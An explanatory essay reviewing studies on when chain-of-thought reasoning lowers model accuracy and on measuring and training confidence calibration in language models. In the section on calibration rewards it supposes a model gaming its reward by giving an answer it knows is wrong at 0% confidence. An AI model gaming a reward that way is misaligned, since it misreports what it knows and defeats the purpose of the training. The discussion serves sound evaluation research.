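People do worse on several tasks when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six of these tasks to test whether chain of thought also hurts models' performance.

One task uses an artificial grammar, a set of points joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with a letter. Any route from start to finish spells a valid string. The model sees 15 valid strings and has to decide whether a new one follows the same rules. Half of the new strings are valid, and the others have one letter changed. People can often tell the difference without being able to say how, and in some experiments they did worse when they tried to put the rules into words.

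Liu and colleagues created 4,400 such problems from 100 grammars. Guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Yes or no only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The largest reported loss, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models on a subset of 440 problems. GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. The models may differ in many ways, but reasoning could still account for most of the gap. In another test on 440 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it was asked to reason first.

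For example, when asked about the valid string DGBDQC, GPT-4o began by claiming that all the examples had seven letters. It then rejected the string for having only six, although nine of the 15 examples were shorter than seven letters. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC appears somewhere in the examples, which is a much better clue to whether the string is valid. But telling GPT-4o to look for such pairs while reasoning raised its accuracy only to 68.4%.

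Reasoning also hurt when a simple rule had exceptions. Models had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by going through the list up to 15 times, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when answering directly and 12.5 when reasoning first. With reasoning, its score levelled off at about eight out of ten, the same as following the simple rule. All six models tested on matching photographs of faces also scored lower with reasoning, although one model's drop could be due to chance.

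The comparison with people failed on the other three tasks:

- **Spotting a contradiction.** People get worse at this after trying to explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true. On one set of statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did worse with it on the same set.
- **Judging when water will reach the rim of a tilted glass.** People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no significant difference to the models, which probably have no such physical intuition to lose.
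- **Choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features.** Deliberation hurts people who can't remember all the features. Models can refer back to the list, and reasoning mostly helped them. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

What hurts people is therefore a useful clue about what might hurt a model, but it needs testing each time.

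These results are for models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the grammar task. Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *SyntaxBench*, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on letter tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to tests of implicit bias, which may also measure statistical associations learned from examples. In these tests, it can help if reasoning weakens the influence of those associations.

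### Hidden rules in four games

A model can succeed at the grammar task without stating the rule. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) required models to state the rules they inferred. The models saw short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed a mixture of normal and invented rules. In one invented chess rule, a piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models had to work out the rules from the moves and results, and GPT-4o judged whether their descriptions were correct.

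Most models found more than 90% of the normal rules. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four without reasoning. For one chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, and the reasoning models less than 25%. However, Jin and colleagues compared different models rather than the same ones with reasoning switched on and off. Size could explain part of the gap, because the version of DeepSeek-R1 they used had only 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

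They then classified the errors in failed chains of thought from three reasoning models. The ranges cover all the models and games:

| Error | What the model did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Split the problem badly, for example by focusing on irrelevant features | 3–14% |
| Solving | Made a mistake while working out a rule | 79–95% |
| Summary | Stopped reasoning too early or too late | 1–8% |

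About half of all failures were solving errors in which the model did arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. In other solving errors, the model generalised from too few moves or invented a rule the record did not support. The tendency to use arithmetic may come from training on mathematics problems, but the study did not test this.

Jin and colleagues tried a different remedy for each kind of error. A template had the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases. Worked examples showed it how to find a rule without using arithmetic. A limit of 1,000 tokens discouraged it from reasoning for too long. Using all three raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning models in most games. In some cases, though, one remedy worked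 better alone than in combination.

The gains show that a more structured prompt can repair much of the damage, but not that the errors in the table caused all of it. The template and examples also gave the models useful information about how to approach the task, which might have helped models without reasoning too.

### Why written reasoning can lower accuracy

One possible explanation is that a model states a wrong rule early and bases the rest of its reasoning on it, as GPT-4o did with its seven-letter rule. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 16 models on nine datasets that required inferring a pattern from examples. On average, the models were 5.1 points more accurate when they answered directly than with a chain-of-thought prompt. In separate tests on two of the datasets, models were better at applying a correct rule than at finding one.

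Models sometimes still gave the right answer after writing down a wrong rule. On one dataset, they found and correctly applied the rule in only 5.3% of cases but answered correctly in 16.7%. They seem to have kept some ability to recognise the pattern directly.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether reasoning does harm just because it separates the examples from the answer. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. Moving the model's reasoning in front of the examples recovered much of the loss, but direct answers were still better. On two datasets, irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning, so both the content of the reasoning and the distance it puts between the examples and the answer seem to matter.

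Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Jin and colleagues describe this with an equation for how far the model's current belief is from the truth:

new error = (1 − step size × alignment) × old error − step size × noise

Alignment measures how well a step addresses the problem, and noise stands for random mistakes. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and there is no noise. With an alignment of 1, each step halves the error. With an alignment of −0.5, each step makes the error 25% larger, and after four steps it is about 2.4 times its original size. If the steps are well aligned, random mistakes do not keep building up in this equation, because later steps shrink earlier errors. The researchers did not measure these quantities in real models, so the equation illustrates the idea but does not test it.

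More direct evidence comes from *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), which found that models often reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. Stopping Qwen3 at the best moment would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 2025 AIME. Choosing that moment requires knowing the answer, so this is an upper limit that a user could not reach in practice. Reasoning can also repair mistakes. On visual puzzles, Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning models recovered from failures more often than instruction-tuned ones, so the net effect depends on the task. On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures and that limiting its length helped.

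Finally, a feature that is easy to describe can displace one that predicts better. The clearest evidence comes from the vehicle task, where GPT-4o settled on the simple rule when asked to reason first. A firm instruction to match licence plates brought its performance with reasoning back to the level of its direct answers. The evidence from the grammar and face tasks is weaker because the researchers had no instruction that removed the loss.

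Reasoning training has not clearly solved these problems. Zheng and colleagues tested three early reasoning models on three of their datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while o1-mini and QwQ-32B did much worse. The reasoning models produced about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly.

### How to detect the problem

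An evaluator can check for this kind of harm by comparing direct and reasoned answers on past cases:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with known outcomes that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the aim is to predict what people will think, their actual ratings can serve as the outcomes.
2. Run each case about ten times with reasoning and ten times without, using the same model, information and answer scale. Make sure that the direct answers contain no working.
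3. Record how much the model actually reasoned. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), thinking mode used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question for a Claude model and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the same setting can mean very different things.
4. Compare accuracy. For likelihoods, take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average it over all cases.
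5. Compare the spread, both between repeated answers to the same case and between different cases. The share of answers from 20% to 80% shows whether the model avoids the middle of the scale.

Counting only right and wrong answers can miss the problem. Suppose an event happens in 60 of 100 similar cases. A model that always gives it a 60% chance and one that always gives it a 90% chance both predict that it will happen, so both are right 60 times. But the average squared error is 0.24 for the first model and 0.33 for the second:

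0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

When reasoning makes repeated answers more alike, it has removed noise if the error also falls, but the model is probably discarding useful uncertainty if the error rises. Reasoning may also change very little. In the study of moral judgments, agreement among five models was almost the same with thinking on and off (0.79 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

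For patterns learned from examples, the evaluator should score ordinary cases and exceptions separately. In the vehicle task, a model that followed the simple rule would score 80% overall but get every exception wrong. If reasoned answers do worse, direct answers are worth trying first, since they also use fewer tokens. When the predictive feature is known, naming it in the prompt may work as well.

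Asking for several estimates in one reply is less certain to help. Jhang found that, on problems where the probability can be calculated, having models weight each estimate raised their average error by 2.75 percentage points.

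## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

To test a model's calibration, an evaluator asks for a probability with every answer and compares those probabilities with an answer key. Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. System A states 95% confidence every time. System B states 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right.

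| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.15 |
| Errors among answers above 80% confidence | 30 of 100 | 6 of 60 |

Expected calibration error, "calibration error" for short, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and averages the gaps:

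calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

All of A's answers fall into one bin, so its error is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. B's accuracy equals its confidence in both bins, so its error is 0. A system that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would also score 0, like the forecaster who always quotes the yearly average.

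AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. B's results contain 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,296 pairs and ties in 708, so B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.79.

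The Brier score is the same average squared error used in the test of everyday likelihoods, but it compares stated confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both kinds of fault raise the score. Stating 50% every time always gives 0.25, which is better than A's score, so A's stated confidence is worse than having none.

If software accepts only answers above 80%, A's 30 errors all get through. B lets through 6 and leaves 40 answers for someone to check, 16 of which were right. (Where to put the threshold depends on what errors and checks cost.)

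On a small test, even a perfectly calibrated system seldom scores exactly 0, because the number of right answers in each bin varies by chance. Such a system with B's pattern of confidence would average about 0.04 on 100 questions, so differences of a few hundredths between two models mean little on a test of that size.

### Reasoning models against prompted models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model got the same instruction to reason step by step, assess its confidence in the answer, and then choose one of ten classes from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The study therefore compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, which few studies of confidence do.

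The questions came from six datasets: two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The researchers report that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Both kinds of model had similar accuracy on the factual questions, so more right answers alone do not explain the better calibration there. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

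The published tables give figures identical to three decimal places for QwQ-32B and Qwen3's thinking mode on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. The count of 33 also does not account for a case in which R1-Distill-Qwen, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had a slightly higher calibration error than Qwen2.5 (0.105 against 0.094). Leaving out the repeated rows and counting that case against the reasoning model gives 26 out of 30, which still supports the main finding.

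The repeated rows matter most for Qwen3, the only pair that used the same weights with thinking on and off. But Yoon and colleagues also report separate runs in which the models stated their confidence only as a phrase, such as "Highly likely". In those runs, thinking lowered Qwen3's calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

The advantage was less reliable when the models had to state a plain number such as 0.95. Most of them became less calibrated, and on NonambigQA three of the four reasoning models had a higher calibration error than their counterparts, though two of the differences were tiny. An evaluator should therefore test calibration in the format the finished system will use.

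*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on a task where the correct probability is known. Its LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual chance.

All 11 models received a step-by-step prompt. The five reasoning models and six chat models predicted about equally well. The reasoning models' predictions had an average 54.2% chance of falling within the range, and the chat models' had a 52.8% chance, when the best possible was 56.8%. But the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average, with an average calibration error of 0.037, while the chat models stated 66.5%, with an error of 0.150. The two groups differ in more than training, and one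 of the chat models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also has a thinking mode. DeepSeek's models are a closer match and showed the same pattern, with an error of 0.031 for the reasoning model, R1, and 0.124 for the chat model, V3.

On hard problems, part of the apparent improvement in calibration comes from getting more answers right. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, gave a chain-of-thought prompt to instruction-tuned models, models trained by imitation, and models with reinforcement learning on top. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.752 and an accuracy of 9.7%, while the version trained by imitation had an error of 0.240 and an accuracy of 65.7%. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence rose from about 85% to 90%, and calibration error fell only because accuracy rose more.

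Reinforcement learning seems to have done more to make confidence reliable. Skywork-32B, which had this further training, was 51.3% accurate on the AIME problems. This was less accurate than the model it started from, but its calibration error was lower, at 0.183, so its average confidence was at most 70%. Its AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.813 for the imitation-trained model and 0.695 for Qwen2.5.

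These gains did not carry over to SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions on which all three models were right only 5 to 7% of the time. Calibration error rose from 0.623 to 0.702 with imitation and returned to 0.624 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA (0.324 against 0.515), but it also answered more of the questions correctly.

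### Which part of the reasoning helps

One question in Yoon and colleagues' study was which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. The researchers interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at every point in its reasoning, and each time it gave the right answer, Cleisthenes. Its confidence, however, rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

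To see whether this was typical, they cut off the reasoning after each tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, on nearly every measure. The instruction-tuned models followed the same step-by-step instruction but showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. Asking a model to reason step by step evidently doesn't supply whatever improves calibration in the reasoning models.

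The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning, mostly with the help of GPT-4.1, and had the model answer again from the edited text. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
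| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking removed all of the improvement in calibration error on TriviaQA and about nine tenths of it on NonambigQA. It removed only about half of the improvement in AUROC on TriviaQA, and less on NonambigQA, so the remaining steps still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

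The editing may exaggerate the effect, because GPT-4.1 kept only the parts of the reasoning that supported the final answer. In one example, the original reasoning about the Order of the Elephant considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark, but the edited text mentioned only Denmark. A model that reads such a one-sided case has good reason to state high confidence. It might have been more cautious after writing a short, direct argument of its own.

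With the hedges removed, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. It was overconfident, but the AUROC went up because the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong. These confidence scores would suit someone who needs only a cut-off, but not someone who uses them to calculate the expected loss from errors.

When Yoon and colleagues extended the reasoning models' chains of thought by adding "Wait," at the end and letting them continue, the extra length alone did not reliably improve calibration.

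### Teaching the same habits with examples

If exploring alternatives is what helps, a prompt might bring it about by showing the model how. Yoon and colleagues took three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on other TriviaQA questions and placed them in the prompts of three instruction-tuned models. The table shows calibration error:

| Family and dataset | One-turn instruction | Two-turn instruction | Three worked examples | Reasoning model |
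|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.042 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| EXAONE 3.5, TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5, NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5, NonambigQA | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.288 |

The researchers' baseline was a two-turn prompt, in which the model first answered and then assessed its confidence. Compared with that baseline, GLM-4's error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and Qwen2.5's from 0.135 to 0.091. But GLM-4 had done much better when it answered and assessed its confidence in one turn, so its gain over the best ordinary prompt was smaller.

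Even when measured against the one-turn instruction, the examples recovered 44% of the gain from reasoning training for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and all of it for the other two models. On NonambigQA they recovered 27% for Qwen2.5, and the other two models had lower errors than their reasoning-trained counterparts. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 points from the two-turn figures. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt can reproduce a benefit of reasoning training, provided it shows how to explore and doubt an answer.

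The examples came from one of the two test datasets. Both datasets consist of factual questions, so the study doesn't show whether the same three examples would help on mathematics or in a specialised field. The examples also make each prompt and reply longer, which offsets some of the saving from a cheaper model.

### Better calibrated and still overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of model in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on easy benchmarks but badly calibrated on hard ones, as happens when confidence stays high regardless of difficulty.

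Telling these models to analyse the question step by step made no real difference to accuracy or calibration, compared with just asking for an answer and a confidence. This is consistent with the benefit of worked examples for instruction-tuned models, because those models didn't already tend to explore alternatives.

The two studies also measured different things. Yoon and colleagues tested whether reasoning models are better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones, while Mei and colleagues measured how much error remains. A model can improve and still be overconfident. R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on NonambigQA was 0.195, much lower than Qwen2.5's 0.297 but still large for anyone who takes the stated probability literally.

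Mei and colleagues tested whether more reasoning effort helps Claude and o3-mini, with mixed results. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose, and calibration error increased by more than accuracy did. Longer reasoning seems to improve calibration when it leads to better answers, but mostly adds confidence when the model lacks the fact.

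This evidence doesn't fully support their headline claim that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, because calibration improved with effort when averaged over the datasets. The claim rests partly on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero by selection, so any increase in confidence counts as error. If confidence rose more on the questions that the models got right, it could still have become a better guide to correctness overall. The 2026 version of the paper describes Mei and colleagues' benchmarks as focused on knowledge-intensive tasks, where extra thinking helps least.

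*ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows that the benefit of more reasoning effort levels off. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

Having a model's reasoning reviewed sometimes corrects overconfidence. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and state a new confidence, without changing the answer. In one case, a model dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. The fresh copy flagged the argument's reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered the figure to 20%. The flaw-finding prompt improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A request to reconsider that didn't mention flaws slightly increased the average error.

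Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that calibration first improves as a model reasons more and then gets worse, because the model becomes committed to its first idea. Their evidence is weak. They used 47 trick questions, obtained 574 usable responses from 1,368 calls, and varied the amount of reasoning for only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its calibration error was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with more and 0.015 with the most, which is nearly the reverse of what they predicted.

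Those calibration errors cannot be right, because calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The paper reports that gap as 0.49 without reasoning and about 0.25 with the most reasoning. If the gaps are correct, longer prompted reasoning made this model less overconfident.

### Confidence in models from 2026

Some newer models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol behaved much like System A. When the evidence was easy to find, it gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. When irrelevant material buried the evidence, rejecting every answer below 90% confidence would have removed only 5 of 123 answers and left 22 of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated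 when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried, so not all advanced models share this fault.

A recent model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study and worse than stating 50% every time. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation in every family.

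How closely confidence matches accuracy still depends on the difficulty of the questions. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the models were generally underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic problems. On the hardest LifeEval questions, which allowed a margin of only one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance of success when the actual chance was 9.6%. People show the same pattern. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

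Confidence can be informative even at the edge of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. The model then tried the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, so in about 71% of pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated probability. The model had already left out the conjectures it considered least promising, so the rest were harder to separate than a random selection would have been.

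### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Reasoning training appears to make this much rarer, at least in open models. Zeng and colleagues counted the questions that models did not attempt on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test:

| Models compared | Instruction-tuned | Trained by imitation | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
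| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

The small reasoning models gave thousands of extra answers in total, with little or no gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of correct answers at 32 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 7.3% with imitation. The imitation-trained model therefore gave wrong answers to most of the questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined. The calibration error figures for these tests leave out unattempted questions, so they don't show this increase in wrong answers.

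Thinking makes models in some families more willing to abstain, but not in others. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of short physics videos. The outcome is clear in one video of each pair, while in the other, something hides it or the video stops before anyone could predict it. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking on and 34% with it off. For Qwen3-VL, the thinking version declined 29%, compared with 38% for the instruction-tuned version.

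Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient had a larger effect than either. Among the models that take video directly, it increased the share of unanswerable questions they declined by a median factor of 1.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 30% to 83%. Its accuracy on the answerable videos stayed at 72%, but the share of them it wrongly declined rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The effect may be smaller on text questions, but the instruction is only one sentence and is easy to test. It also works on reasoning models, unlike a request to think step by step.

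### Training that rewards calibration

Because ordinary reasoning training rewards only right answers, it encourages guessing: a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal or an honest statement of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model's stated confidence counts too:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.04.

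Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*. The average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The remaining term, p², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, and −0.33 if it states 95%.

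This matters because a model rewarded for calibration alone could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. With the formula above, a deliberate mistake like this scores 0, less than the average of 0.09 for the honest 30% answer. A harsher penalty can make deliberate mistakes worthwhile again. If the researchers had used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, the honest answer would have scored −0.31 on average, worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

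Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary reward and with the new one. They took one set of training questions from HotpotQA and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence to answer.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
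| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward brought the error close to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. The error was still 0.21 on other kinds of question, so the improvement carried over only in part. Training on mathematics gave similar results. The error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

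The third row shows the effect of prompting instead. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence recovered about 9% of the improvement on HotpotQA and 28% on the other tests. The prompt described the analysis but gave no examples of it, which may be why it achieved less than the worked examples in Yoon and colleagues' study, though the models also differ greatly in size.

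This result is somewhat at odds with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards improved calibration on reasoning tasks. The amount of reasoning may explain the difference. Damani and colleagues' ordinary model wrote an average of only 92 tokens on HotpotQA, which leaves little room to consider alternatives, while Zeng and colleagues tested models that had learned from long reasoning traces.

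*CALIBER* (2026) refines the idea by having the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after. The model is trained to estimate first the chance that it can solve the question, and then the chance that the particular answer it gave is right.

Buyers can ask a developer whether its training rewarded calibration. Someone with an open model and a set of answers marked right or wrong can also train a second model to predict when the first is right, though they then have to run both. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the better of two such classifiers had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests.

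### Other signals of confidence

Token probabilities, which an evaluator might use instead of a confidence number that the model writes, are a poor guide to whether an answer is right after written reasoning. The reasoning has usually named the final answer already, so the model is almost certain to repeat it, right or wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on images and found that reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most settings. For one model on visual mathematics, calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

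Confidence can also be measured by asking the same question several times and taking the share of replies that agree, which works better for reasoning models. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that the study could compare. Agreement was the best of three measures in 13 of the 16 with reasoning, while token probability was the best in 13 of the 16 without it. Generating several replies takes more compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still appear certain.

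Wording is a further signal, since readers naturally take "clearly" and "perhaps" as signs of confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two across seven models. For each step of the reasoning, another model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the model's internal confidence in that step from its token probabilities, from its internal activity, and from how often it wrote a consistent step when they ran it again. The score for a step was

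1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Reasoning training alone did not bring the confidence models express in words closer to their internal confidence. Prompts that narrow this gap in instruction-tuned models mostly failed on reasoning models. The three estimates of internal confidence often differed for the same text, so a score based on only one calls for caution.

QwQ-32B's wording was less decisive on the harder test, but its accuracy fell much more. It answered 86.9% of AIME problems correctly and 11.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while the average decisiveness of its reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The decisiveness rating covers every step, not just the conclusion, so it need not match accuracy, but a reader who judged by tone would badly underestimate the difference in accuracy between the two tests.

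### Running the test on a model under consideration

The evaluator can also ask the model for its confidence in the comparison that measures accuracy, which has three versions: thinking on, thinking off with a step-by-step prompt, and thinking off with a few worked examples that explore alternatives. The examples should come from the buyer's own field and should not appear in the test. All three versions need the same confidence scale. Named classes with ranges are a sensible first choice, since they worked better than plain numbers for most of the models Yoon and colleagues tested.

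The results should show accuracy at each level of confidence, separately for easy and hard questions, because an average can hide underconfidence on one group and overconfidence on the other. Counting refusals also helps, as does including some questions that nobody could answer from the material provided.

If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, the evaluator can correct its stated confidence without changing the model. The evaluator uses half of the test questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, and the other half to check whether the correction holds. An answer that GPT-5.6-sol gives at 98% confidence would then be treated as having about an 82% chance of being right, on questions like those in the audit. The evaluator has to redo the correction when the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

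This kind of correction cannot separate answers that the model gives the same confidence. For System A, it would replace the stated 95% with 70% on every answer. The calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5, and someone would still have to check all 100 answers to find the 30 wrong ones.

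## Judging an answer by its written reasoning

A chain of thought can be valid, it can cause the answer, and it can persuade a reader. None of these guarantees the others.

The steps are valid if each one follows from the question and the steps before it, as 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 do in the apples problem. They cause the answer if the model would have answered differently without them or with different steps. If someone changes the 3 to a 5 and the model still answers 9, that number did not determine the answer. The steps are persuasive if they make a reader more willing to accept the answer. The argument for switching doors in the golden sheep problem might do this, although it is wrong.

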